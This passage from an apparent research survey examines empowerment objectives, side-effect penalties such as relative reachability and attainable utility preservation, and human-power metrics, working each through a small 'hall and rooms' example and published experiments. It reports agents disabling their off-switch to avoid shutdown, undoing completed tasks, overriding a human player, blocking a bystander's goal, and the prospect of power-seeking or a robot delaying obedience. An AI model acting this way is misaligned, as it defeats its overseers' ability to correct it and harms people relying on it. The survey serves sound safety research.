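A low weight could stop the agent from reaching the goal at all. In a 12-by-12 grid, the goal was at the edge, and the shortest route to it from some places went through a narrow tunnel. At µ = 0.03, an agent in front of the tunnel neither went through nor took the long way round. At µ = 0.04, it went in and stopped one cell past the entrance. Agents that approached the goal in the open also stopped short of it at these weights, because they had fewer moves near the edge of the grid. At µ = 0.17, the agent reached the goal from every starting point.

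Another grid had two goals. The path to one crossed cells with an extra penalty, and the path to the other crossed cells where moves often went astray. At both weights shown, the agent walked up the middle, where it could still reach either goal, until it had to choose. With a lower weight on the task, it accepted the penalty to avoid the cells where it had less control.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani's reason for taking a longer, more open route is that the goal may change. They moved the goal to a random place after five to eight steps and compared an agent that had taken such a route with one that had headed straight into a tunnel. Over 10,000 runs, the first agent did no worse after the change and perhaps slightly better. That is a small benefit, and if the goal had stayed where it was, the longer route would only have added steps.

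They conclude that "agents keep their empowerment to lose it at later stages", when new tasks arrive. This explains why an agent would wait in the hall if it might later learn that it wants B. But an agent that already knows it wants A, and will not change its mind, gains nothing by waiting.

### Assistants that clear the way

Empowerment has also become an objective for AI assistants, which then try to increase someone else's influence. This approach is attractive because the assistant does not have to guess what the person wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with heavy objects that block a person's way down a hallway. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or it could move the objects and let them walk.

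Their first experiment compared the empowerment assistant with one that inferred a person's goal from their movements. The simulated person was in a grid world, hemmed in by blocks that only the assistant could move. When the person started in the center with a block on each side, they reached the goal in all 100 trials with the empowerment assistant. The goal-inferring assistant also succeeded every time when it had to consider only two goals and one of them was right. Its success rate fell to 55 percent when neither was right, and to 50 percent when it had to consider every cell in the grid. It sometimes put a block on the cell the person was trying to reach. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues about the goal.

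Successful trials with the empowerment assistant took an average of 4.8 steps, compared with 2.57 for an assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates and 1.91 for one that knew the goal. In this experiment, empowerment helped people finish, but knowing their goal helped more.

Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's controls. It earned a reward for successful landings but could not see where the flags were. One version also earned a small bonus for empowerment, which the researchers estimated from how widely the lander's position varied across ten random simulated continuations. Players landed successfully 33 percent of the time with this version and 17 percent of the time with the version that had no bonus. They also agreed more strongly that the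 copilot with the bonus had made parts of the task easier, but the difference in how much control they felt was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Landing ends the game, so the lander can't go anywhere afterward. When the researchers gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, which could prevent landing altogether. The bonus depended on where the lander could go, not on who was steering, so it did not penalize this interference. The copilot helped people land only because the bonus was a small addition to a reward for landing.

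### Influence under actual behavior

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) changed the objective to *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between a person's current action and a later state, given how the person actually behaves. This is easier to estimate from data because it drops the maximum over all possible mixtures of actions. The assistant tries to maximize the discounted sum of effective empowerment over time.

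The change matters in the hall, where a person who is certain to enter A has no effective empowerment even before going in, because an observer learns nothing from seeing them do it. If the assistant's model assigns equal probability to the three rooms, the person has 1.58 bits in the hall and 0 in the room. Effective empowerment therefore depends on how predictable the person is as well as on what they could do.

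Myers and colleagues proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the reward a person obtains, averaged over many possible goals. They assumed that the person can eventually reach any state, but someone already in room A cannot. Because the bound applies to an average over goals, it also does not guarantee that the assistant will help with the person's actual goal.

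They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated human player. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with the new assistant, 69 with one that acted at random and 5 with the earlier method from *AvE*. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 8.4, 6.0 and 5.7. The assistant helped the simulated player finish dishes, but in this game the player can still make other dishes after finishing one.

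Myers and colleagues say that perhaps the main risk of their approach is that an assistant that maximizes empowerment might work against choices that reduce people's options. A family that has a child, for example, has far fewer options for where to go on vacation. Myers and colleagues say that assistants should not work against such a choice, but nothing in the objective prevents it.

### Leaving the last step to the person

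One programming assistant has avoided part of this problem by writing only the predictable code. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to continue a program while the next stretch of text was easy to predict, then stop. A person typing boilerplate code has little influence on how the program turns out, because almost anyone would have typed the same thing. If the assistant writes that part, the person's next keystroke is more likely to be a real decision.

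Ellis and colleagues tested an assistant with the stopping rule on 554 competitive programming problems, using another language model to simulate the programmer. On average, the simulated programmer's success rate was 192 percent higher than with an assistant trained on the same programs without the rule.

They also ran a double-blind study in which 18 people spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Of the participants, 78 percent preferred the empowerment assistant to an untrained model whose suggestions had a length limit. Participants accepted 8.1 percent of the empowerment assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the other model's, and deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. These figures show that people found the assistant less of a nuisance, but not that they completed more programs with it.

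In the formal model behind this assistant, finishing the program leads to an absorbing state, and only the person can choose to finish. The assistant can suggest text, which the person can reject, but it has no action that keeps the program open. It learns from programs that people or models have already written, so it is never rewarded for prolonging the work. Unlike the copilot in Lunar Lander, it cannot protect the person's options by preventing the person from using those options.

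An assistant that can act on its surroundings may still get in someone else's way. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put an assistant, its user and a bystander in 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to maximize the user's effective empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would be if the assistant acted at random. The bystander's empowerment was lower with the trained assistant in 27 to 56 percent of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. In some of these layouts, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the run.

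Whenever the user or the bystander reached a goal in these grids, a new one appeared elsewhere, so completing a goal never ended their activity. Even so, protecting options interfered with reaching goals. Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, this one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the others. But the user, who was rewarded only for reaching goals, reached significantly fewer of them.

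## Reachability and attainable-utility penalties on tasks that cannot be undone

Unlike an agent that only maximizes empowerment, an agent with a side-effect penalty still has a task, and it can give up options if the task's reward outweighs the penalty. Whether it enters room A depends on how heavily the penalty is weighted and what it counts as a loss.

The main reason to penalize the loss of options is that the designers may have specified the wrong task. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a repeated game in which the designers write a reward function, see what the agent does, and correct the function. A correction comes too late if the agent has already broken the equipment it would need for the corrected task. Likewise, if the designers discover that they meant room B, an agent in room A can no longer help them.

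### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues compare the state the agent is in, s, with a *baseline* state, s′. One natural baseline is *inaction*, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. For every state x, they define the reachability R(s; x) as γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent needs to get from s to x. It is 1 for the state the agent is already in and 0 for a state it can never reach. If chance plays a part, R is the expected value under the best policy. The relative reachability penalty is the average loss over all states:

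d(s; s′) = average over x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The agent's total reward at each step is its task reward minus β × d, where β is a weight that the designer chooses. Taking the maximum with 0 is called truncation. With truncation, states that have become easier to reach add nothing and cannot cancel losses elsewhere.

In the hall, doing nothing means waiting, so the baseline is the hall itself. With γ = 0.9, entering room A has these effects:

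| State | Reachability from the hall | Reachability from A | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Room A | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Room B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Room C | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The penalty is (1 + 0 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.7. Room A adds nothing because the agent's present state counts as fully reachable. In this respect the measure is more favorable than POWER to an agent that has reached its goal, since POWER leaves out the reward at the present state. But the penalty is also 0.7 for an agent that wanted A and fell into B, because the formula weights every state equally, whatever the task.

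If the doors open both ways, the penalty for entering A is only 0.07, all of it due to the extra walking. Without discounting, it would be 0, compared with 0.75 for a room with no way out. In the pass-through hall, which has five states, the penalty is 0.56 when the agent enters A and 0.74 one step later, in the empty final state. The penalty rises partly because A has also become unreachable, which counts as a loss even though the agent has already achieved its goal there.

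Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty on lost empowerment can miss damage, because an agent could destroy one option and create another, leaving its empowerment unchanged. In their example, the agent replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, and the vase breaks instead. Relative reachability still penalizes the broken vase because it counts states individually.

A cruder alternative penalizes the agent only for making the baseline state itself harder to reach. On a task that cannot be undone, this penalty reaches its maximum at the first irreversible step and stays there. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* observes that an agent that must break an egg would then receive no additional penalty for setting the kitchen on fire.

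Krakovna and colleagues tested this on a small grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, from which nothing can retrieve it, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. Neither choice lets the agent return to exactly the starting position. Agents with the cruder penalty took the short path and pushed the box into the corner, while agents with relative reachability pushed it to the right. A penalty can therefore be useful even if it applies to every way of doing an irreversible task, but it must be higher for the careless way than for the careful way. The hall has only one way into A, so there the penalty can affect only whether the agent goes in.

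### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli replaced the list of states with a list of *auxiliary* goals, which can be any reward functions. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for goal i. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* or AUP, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment:

penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)|

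AUP reward = task reward − λ × penalty/scale

The scale is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, wait), so the result does not depend on the units of the rewards. The weight λ roughly reflects how much the designer distrusts the task reward. Heitzig and Potham's capability, introduced later for human power, combines features of reachability and attainable utility.

With one auxiliary goal for each room, entering A has the following effect.

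| Auxiliary goal | Value of entering A | Value of waiting | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in A | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| Be in B | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Be in C | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The changes add up to 17.1. Dividing by the scale, 3 × 8.1 = 24.3, gives a penalty of about 0.7 × λ. This is close to the relative reachability penalty, but it also counts the agent's increased ability to occupy room A. An agent that falls into B receives exactly the same penalty, because the three goals have equal weight.

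Turner and colleagues penalized an agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them because it might otherwise avoid shutdown. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off, and it could prevent this by hiding in the factory. Hiding would leave it better able to pursue nearly every goal than being off would, so a penalty that counts only losses would not discourage it from hiding.

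They tested this in a grid where the agent would be shut down after two steps unless it disabled its off-switch. Agents whose penalty counted only losses disabled the switch, including one that used relative reachability. The agent with the full version of AUP, which also counted gains and looked nine steps ahead, left the switch alone. Krakovna and colleagues got a similar result with their own implementation, but warned that penalizing gains can also hinder an agent from making changes that people want. In the hall, penalizing the gain makes little difference, since the two losses make up 16.2 of the 17.1.

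### When finishing ends the episode

The penalty for completing the goal was much clearer in the grids. In four of the five, reaching the goal ended the episode. The agent could then earn no reward for any auxiliary goal, so every auxiliary value fell to 0. The penalty therefore equalled the scale, and the agent received 1 − λ for finishing, regardless of what the goal was or how carefully the agent had reached it.

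With λ above 1, the agent never finished. Turner and colleagues set λ to 0.67 by default, which left a reward of 0.33 for reaching the goal. That was enough for the agent to finish, which is why a penalty that treats the end of the task as the loss of everything could still perform well. Every way of finishing received the same final penalty, so the agent's choice of route depended on what it did before the end.

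The full version of AUP got the best outcome in all five grids. It kept a crate out of a corner, avoided bumping into a person, left the off-switch alone, rescued a vase without putting it back in danger, and did not block a pallet on its way to someone. An ordinary learner failed the first three tests. Five random auxiliary goals were enough, even though they contained no information about crates or people.

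*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a set of much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent preserved its ability to pursue a single random goal. It completed its assigned task and avoided many side effects, with only a modest loss in performance.

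On the podcast AXRP, Turner gave an intuitive explanation of why a random goal helps: the ability to do one thing usually goes with the ability to do others, and an agent that dies loses both. Most irreversible damage closes off many goals at once, so tracking an agent's ability to achieve a few arbitrary goals can reveal it. If the agent in the hall had "be in A" as its only auxiliary goal, it would register a change of 0.9 for entering A and 8.1 for falling into B, so success would be penalized less than failure. But it would register no change for losing B and C when it entered A.

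### Using the agent's own goal

In 2020, Turner proposed a version of AUP whose only auxiliary goal is the agent's own goal. The concern had shifted from broken vases to very capable agents that seize power. Such an agent might find a plan that greatly increased its ability to achieve its own goal without changing the auxiliary values. For example, it could build a machine that restrained it whenever it tried to pursue an auxiliary goal. This plan no longer works if the auxiliary goal is the agent's own.

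Using the agent's own goal creates an obvious problem, because the agent would have to pay for every reward it earned. Turner's revised formula removes the immediate reward and ignores losses:

penalty = λ × max(V\*(after the action) − V\*(after waiting), 0) / (V\*(now) − Q(now, wait))

All the values are for the agent's own goal. The denominator is what the agent would lose by waiting one step. On the AXRP podcast, Turner said the aim is to penalize an agent for greatly increasing its ability to achieve its main goal, but not for "actually just making widgets".

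The formula achieves this at the last step if the reward is for the action that completes the task. Suppose the agent in the hall receives a reward of 1 for entering A and 1 for each step it stays there. The hall and the room are then both worth 10, so entering carries no penalty. If the agent is rewarded only once, for entering, its remaining value falls from 1 to 0, and the formula ignores the fall. Likewise, a person who eats a meal would not be penalized for having no meal left.

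The result changes if the agent is rewarded for being in the room, as elsewhere in the hall example. The agent's value then rises from 9 to 10 on entry, and the formula counts this rise as a gain in ability. Dividing the rise by the 0.9 that the agent would lose by waiting gives a penalty of about 1.1 × λ. Excluding the reward at the new state, as POWER does, would remove this penalty. So whether the formula counts arrival as achievement or as a gain in power can depend on how the reward is assigned, even when that choice doesn't change what happens.

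The steps before the last one pose a deeper problem. If the agent starts in a corridor one step from the hall and the reward is attached to entering A, walking into the hall raises its value from 9 to 10 and again incurs a penalty of about 1.1 × λ. The agent has only walked toward the door, but the formula represents both getting closer to a goal and acquiring the means to achieve it as a higher value for that goal. The formula can therefore distinguish completing a task from preparing to complete it, but it can distinguish ordinary preparation from amassing far more resources than the task needs only by the size of the increase.

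Turner tried the formula in the off-switch grid. The agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas a simpler version of AUP had done so at any value up to 1. Completing the level incurred no penalty; only the steps leading up to it did. These results are encouraging for shutdown, but other researchers objected that an agent with this penalty might do nothing at a high λ and maximize its reward at a low one, with no useful setting in between.

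The formula also offers no protection against side effects. An agent that wants A can destroy B and C without penalty, and if it falls into B by mistake, its value drops to 0 and it is again not penalized. In the 2021 interview, Turner still thought a suitable measure might exist, but was inclined to think there was no clean way to stop power-seeking within a framework of maximizing utility.

### Finishing the task and then undoing it

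Penalties can also give an agent a reason to undo a task it has completed, which researchers call *offsetting*. This happens when the penalty compares the world with a baseline in which the agent never acted. Completing the task moves the world away from that baseline, and the penalty continues until the agent moves the world back.

Suppose the hall has two-way doors and the agent receives a single reward for entering A. With relative reachability and the inaction baseline, it receives a penalty of 0.07 × β for each step it stays in A and no penalty once it returns to the hall. Its best plan is to enter A, collect the reward and leave. In the original hall, the agent cannot leave A, which makes the penalty for completing the task high but also prevents the agent from undoing the task afterwards.

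Krakovna and colleagues built a grid environment to test for offsetting. A vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off, and the episode then continues until step 20. Agents whose penalty used the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability rescued the vase, collected the reward and put it back on the belt to break. On a scale from 0 for this behavior to 1 for the best possible outcome, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

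Undiscounted relative reachability with truncation avoided the problem. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so this version gave no penalty for it, and the agent had nothing to offset. When Krakovna and colleagues penalized gains in reachability as well as losses, the undiscounted version failed too, because it penalized the agent for creating a future in which the vase survived.

To fix this, they adopted the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which AUP had introduced. It compares acting now with doing nothing now, given everything the agent has already done. The agent incurs a penalty for each change once, when it makes the change, and cannot cancel the penalty by reversing the change. With this baseline, the agent left the rescued vase alone under every penalty they tested.

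The stepwise baseline also lowers the total penalty in the original hall, although the agent loses just as much by entering A. Under the inaction baseline, an agent in A is penalized 0.7 × β at every step, for a discounted total of 7 × β. Entering A is worth 9, so the agent enters only if β is below about 1.3. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized 0.7 × β only once, because after it enters, doing nothing would also leave it in A. It therefore enters as long as β is below about 12.9.

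### When undoing is the right thing to do

Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The usual correction is to simulate the agent taking the action and then doing nothing for a while, and compare that with doing nothing throughout. Krakovna and colleagues note another weakness, which this correction does not remove. When an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any point would lead to a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

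*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives an example in which offsetting is desirable. An agent has to open the door of a house to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent incurs the penalty for the predicted damage when it opens the door. After that, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so preventing the damage does not reduce the agent's penalty. Turner added on AXRP that closing the door would incur a second penalty, because it changes what the agent could achieve compared with leaving the door open.

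The inaction baseline handles the door correctly because the vase is intact in the world where the agent stayed at home. But the same baseline makes the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. The cases differ because rescuing the vase was the task itself, while opening the door was only a way of getting to the store.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, gave a starker example of undoing the purpose, in which an AI cures cancer and then kills as many people as the disease would have killed. Filan suggested protecting the effects an agent was meant to bring about while letting it undo effects that were only a means to them. Another suggestion was to treat people's responses differently from mechanical consequences such as the wind. Turner expected both distinctions to become messy and exploitable in unusual cases.

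*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* proposes using the task reward to distinguish effects the agent should keep from those it should undo. If the agent receives a reward in every state where the vase is off the belt, it gives up future rewards by putting the vase back. In the two-way hall, an agent that earns 1 for each step in A similarly has a reason to stay, provided the penalty is not too large. For tasks with one-off rewards, another option is to restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns one. The completed task then becomes part of the new baseline, and the agent is no longer penalized for it.

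### Rewarding what remains possible afterward

The same paper also deals with the end of a task differently from AUP. It assumes that the world continues and that the agent will receive another, still unknown task in whatever state the first one leaves behind. The agent gets an extra reward for how well it could do that next task:

extra reward(s) = β × D(s) × average over tasks i of V\*ᵢ(s)

Each possible task is to reach one particular state, and its value V\*ᵢ is γ raised to the number of steps needed, as with reachability. All states are equally likely to be the next target. D is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that, because the discount rate γ is here the chance that the current task continues for another step.

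The penalty therefore applies in full when the agent completes the task. Suppose that entering A ends the current task. The average value of future tasks is 0.925 in the hall and 0.25 in A, where the only task the agent can still do is to be in A. With two-way doors, the value in A is 0.88. If finishing earns a single reward of 1, the agent will enter A when β is below about 1.5 in the original hall and about 22 in the two-way version. The designer can therefore set a much higher β without stopping the agent from finishing when the task leaves future options open.

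This basic version can lead the agent to interfere with other people's goals. In a grid modeled on a sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a belt toward a hungry person. Once the person eats it, no future task can involve the dish, so the agent has a reason to take it away. Like the agent entering room A, the person achieves a goal by using up an option.

To prevent this, the researchers imagined a second agent that does nothing during the current task and then attempts the same future task. The real agent gets credit only when both reach the target, so it gains nothing from saving dishes that would have disappeared anyway. In a deterministic world, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability. In room A, the average falls from 0.25 to 0.225 because the second agent is still in the hall and needs a step to catch up. This is 0.7 below the hall's 0.925, so the penalty is the same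 as before.

The experiments included two puzzles based on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. The agent had to collect coins that disappeared when it picked them up, so the task could not be undone. Boxes stood in the way, and the agent could save time by pushing them against walls, where they got stuck. The table shows the average number of unwanted effects per episode. An unwanted effect is interference with the dish in the sushi grid, and a broken vase or stuck boxes in the others.

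| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline, approximated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

An agent rewarded for being able to return to the start lost that reward when it collected its first coin, and then had no reason to be careful with the boxes. The future-task agent went around the boxes because it could still preserve tasks that involved moving one. The exact method ran out of memory on the three-coin puzzle. The neural network could handle that puzzle but left about one box stuck per episode.

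The researchers tried penalty weights (β) from 0.3 to 1,000 to find the highest one that still let the agent finish. This search is easy in a small grid that they can run thousands of times, but harder when even one irreversible mistake matters.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the penalty's weight while the agent is working. Their method keeps AUP's sum of absolute differences from a cautious default action, but replaces the auxiliary values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. The weight rises after a harmful outcome and falls after a safe one, so that the long-run rate of harm stays near a chosen target. In modified software-engineering tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that had been made to act against its instructions. In text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical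 violations while preserving the agent's reward.

With such scores, the penalty for finishing an irreversible task is 0 if every overseer rates finishing the same as the default action, however many options disappear. But the penalty uses the absolute value of each difference, so an overseer that rates the finished task far above doing nothing adds as much to the penalty as one that rates it equally far below.

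## A human power metric that changed how it counts attained goals

Side-effect penalties protect an agent's own ability to pursue other goals, which is meant to preserve people's options too. A more direct approach is to measure people's abilities and make them the objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI system, called the robot, that tries to increase human power. The robot does not try to learn what people currently want, because goals change and the same behavior can fit several goals. Instead, it needs a list of goals a person might have and a model of how the person would act on each.

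They tested the idea in a small grid where a locked door shut a simulated person in. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Every open cell was a possible goal, so a person who reached one cell could walk on to another. The hall is a harder case because attaining one goal there ends all the others. The 2025 paper and Heitzig and Potham's August 2026 paper use different rules for goals a person has already attained.

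### Two rules for an attained goal

Both papers treat a goal as a set of states. They score how well the person could attain each goal and then combine the scores. In the 2025 paper, the score for goal g in state s is

V(s, g) = E[U(s′, g) + γ × V(s′, g)]

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the person's discount rate. U is 1 if s′ is in the goal and 0 otherwise, so the person earns credit for a goal on the step that takes them into it. Heitzig and Potham also require that nobody can get from one state in a goal to another in the same goal. Otherwise a person could earn the credit twice, and V would no longer be a probability. V is therefore 0 for a goal that the person has already attained, since they cannot enter it again.

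The 2026 paper replaces V with *capability*, the discounted probability that a person would attain a given goal if they pursued it:

- C(s, g) = 1 if s belongs to the goal
- C(s, g) = 0 if s is a final state outside the goal
- C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)] in all other cases

The value of 1 comes from Heitzig and Potham's axiom C3, which also requires every unattained goal to score less than 1 because goals can become irrelevant over time. The calculation stops when the person enters the goal, so nobody can earn credit twice and the earlier restriction on goals is unnecessary.

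The rest of the calculation is the same in both papers. *Individual power*, in bits, adds up the scores over all possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ of the sum over g of C(s, g)^ζ

The 2025 paper uses V in place of C. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which makes reliable abilities count for more. With ζ = 2, the preferred value in both papers, the sum is 2 for a person who can choose between two certain outcomes, but 4 × (1/2)² = 1 for a person who can only choose between two coin tosses with four possible outcomes in all.

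For a goal that the person has not yet attained, C is γ times V, because the 2026 formula discounts the final step and the 2025 formula does not. This scales all unattained goals by the same factor, so it cannot change how they compare. The important difference is that an attained goal adds 0 to the sum in the 2025 formula and 1 in the 2026 formula. The earlier rule resembles POWER, which leaves out the present reward, and the later rule resembles reachability, which counts the present state in full.

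### The hall under both rules

The 2026 paper assumes that no state can recur, so the person can't wait in the hall and must choose a room at the first step. Suppose their discount rate is 0.9.

Under the 2025 formula, each room has a V of 1 because it is one step away and the formula does not discount that step. The sum is 3, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Once the person is in room A, they cannot enter another room, so the sum is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity.

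Heitzig and Potham meant to exclude this. They require a list of goals wide enough that every possible course of events fulfills at least one, and conclude that the sum is always positive. But this requirement guarantees a positive sum only until the person attains the goal. In a supplement, they give final states a sum of 1, which is 0 bits, because the person can reach only the outcome that has come about. This value is sensible but does not follow from their formula, which does not count an outcome once the person has reached it.

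The 2026 formula produces this value directly. It requires the hall to belong to some goal, and the simplest choice is the goal of being in the hall. That goal contributes 1 to the sum and each room contributes 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 3.43, which gives 1.78 bits. In room A, the goal of being there contributes 1 and the others contribute 0, so the person has 0 bits.

A person who wanted A and fell into B also has 0 bits, because being in B is one of the possible goals. In this example, counting an attained goal keeps the logarithm finite but does not distinguish success from failure.

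The new rule also changes the scores of people who have no control. The table compares an ordinary floor with the conveyor belt that carries everyone into A and with a floor that drops the person into a random room.

| Situation | 2025 formula | 2026 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, ordinary floor | 1.58 bits | 1.78 bits |
| Hall, belt into A | 0 bits | 0.86 bits |
| Hall, floor leading to a random room | −1.58 bits | 0.34 bits |
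| Room A | Undefined, or 0 bits by the supplement | 0 bits |

On the belt, the person cannot affect anything, yet the 2026 formula gives them 0.86 bits. They have already attained the goal of being in the hall and are certain to attain the goal of being in A, so the sum is 1 + 0.81. A longer belt gives a higher score. If it carries the person through five rooms in a row, and being in each room is a separate goal, they start with 1.92 bits, which is more than the person who can choose freely among three rooms has.

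The random floor also weakens an argument for setting ζ to 2. Heitzig and Potham compare a person who can choose freely among k outcomes with one who faces k equally likely outcomes and has no influence. They want the two scores to be opposites, log₂ k and −log₂ k, which requires ζ = 2. The 2025 column shows this symmetry, but the 2026 column does not, because its scores cannot be negative. The argument works only if the list of goals leaves out the person's starting state, an omission the 2026 paper does not otherwise allow.

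### Why every state needs a goal

*Coverage* requires every state to belong to at least one possible goal. This keeps the sum from falling below 1, so individual power is never below 0. In a footnote to their proof, Heitzig and Potham call this assumption "crucial", because without it their axioms would force the measure to be zero everywhere.

The problem comes from an axiom that a person's power across two unrelated situations should be the sum of their power in each. Suppose someone in the hall is also playing a board game that doesn't affect the hall. Their combined goals are pairs, such as being in A and winning the game. The proof treats the capability for a pair as the product of the two separate capabilities, which is not exact when there is discounting.

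Suppose that the person cannot attain any goal in the board game and that the measure gives this hopeless position some finite score, z. Every pair of goals then has a capability of 0, so the combined situation is also hopeless and scores z. But additivity requires it to score z plus the person's power in the hall, so their power in the hall must be 0. The same argument works for any other situation, so the measure would give everyone zero power in every situation. Additivity causes this result, although the footnote attributes it to an axiom about delays.

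Coverage avoids the collapse by ensuring that a person has always attained something. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues adopt the opposite rule, that no goal counts as attained at the start, and accept that a hopeless position then scores minus infinity.

The reason for coverage is therefore mathematical and doesn't imply that a person in room A is content or has kept some influence. Heitzig and Potham often do without coverage. When they compare individual power with empowerment, they say in a footnote that the starting state belongs to no goal. Their examples about confirming orders and about how many options to offer also count only the final outcomes.

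### When arriving counts as a gain

Coverage requires at least one goal per state but sets no maximum, so a single room can satisfy many goals at once. Suppose the list contains 14 goals that only room A satisfies, such as sitting by its window or hearing its clock. The sum is 1 + 16 × 0.81 = 13.96 in the hall and 14 in room A. Entering A therefore slightly increases the person's power, even though they can never do anything else afterward. With a discount rate of 0.99, it would take 149 such goals for entering A to increase their power.

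The increase is possible because an attained goal counts for 1 and a goal one step away for only 0.81. Average optimal value also rises when the person enters if enough of the weight is on A. Under the 2025 formula, entering a room with no way out can never raise the score, because the person has nothing left to enter.

Heitzig and Potham recognize that the list of goals can distort the result by dividing some goals into many more variations than others. In an appendix, they suggest making each state its own goal. The present state then always contributes 1, and entering a room with no way out can never raise a person's power. This protects against padding the list, but it makes the list depend on how finely the robot's model divides the world into states. If someone splits one room into ten states, it becomes ten goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximizing this kind of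 objective can exploit the choice of goals.

### How often to ask for confirmation

The confirmation example mentioned earlier tests how the measure handles an irreversible order. A person wants the robot to do either A or B, and at each step they name the wrong one with probability ε. The robot commits in advance to act once the person has stated the same order k times in a row. If their statements disagree, the process starts again.

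The probability of k correct statements is p = (1 − ε)^k, and the probability of k wrong ones is ε^k. The process starts again with the remaining probability, q = 1 − p − ε^k. Each round takes k steps, so the person's capability for the outcome they want is

C = γ^k × p / (1 − γ^k × q)

The table gives the results for a discount rate of 0.99 and an error rate of 0.1. The middle columns show what the robot has to balance.

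| Statements of the order | Chance of the right outcome | Average number of steps | Capability, 2026 | Ability, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 1 | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| Two | 98.8% | 2.4 | 0.964 | 0.984 |
| Three | 99.9% | 4.1 | 0.958 | 0.988 |

A second statement removes most of the errors. A third removes nearly all the rest but is not worth the additional delay, so the robot in the 2026 paper asks for confirmation once. If the person were more patient, with a discount rate of 0.999, it would ask twice. A robot that maximized empowerment would have no reason to ask, because empowerment does not account for human mistakes.

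The 2025 paper finds that three statements are best in the same example because its calculation leaves the whole first round undiscounted, which makes long rounds look better than they are. The difference comes from this discounting, not from how the paper treats attained goals. Its general formula would leave only the last step undiscounted, giving 0.900, 0.974 and 0.968 for one, two and three statements, so two statements would be best in the 2025 paper as well.

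Both calculations add up the capabilities for A and B only. Coverage would also require a goal for the state in which the robot waits for the order, but that goal would add the same amount for every k, so the best number of statements would not change.

### Whether the robot will eventually obey

Heitzig and Potham use this example to support their claim that the robot will eventually obey, because otherwise the person could never attain the goal. This is right about a robot that would never obey, because capability depends on what the robot will actually do. If it would never open the door to A, the person's capability for A is 0 from the start. This gives the robot a reason to be the kind of system that obeys at some point, but not a reason to obey now, because a plan to open the door at the next step also gives the person a high capability. At that step, the robot can make the same comparison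 again.

The confirmation example cannot settle the question. First, the robot's commitment is binding, so it has no choice once the person has confirmed. Second, the robot in the example has a discount rate of 0, so it considers only the person's power when they start giving the order, and the loss of power after it obeys does not affect its decision.

In the supplement to the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham say that a robot with a higher discount rate would ask for confirmation more often, because delay preserves the person's later power. If so, the robot's concern for the future would make it less obedient, though how much less is an open question.

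In both papers, the robot also maximizes "softly", meaning it favors better actions but takes every available action with some probability. If it can open the door at each step, and the probability that it does so never falls below some fixed level above zero, it will eventually open the door by chance, even if the objective favors keeping it shut.

### One step of delay

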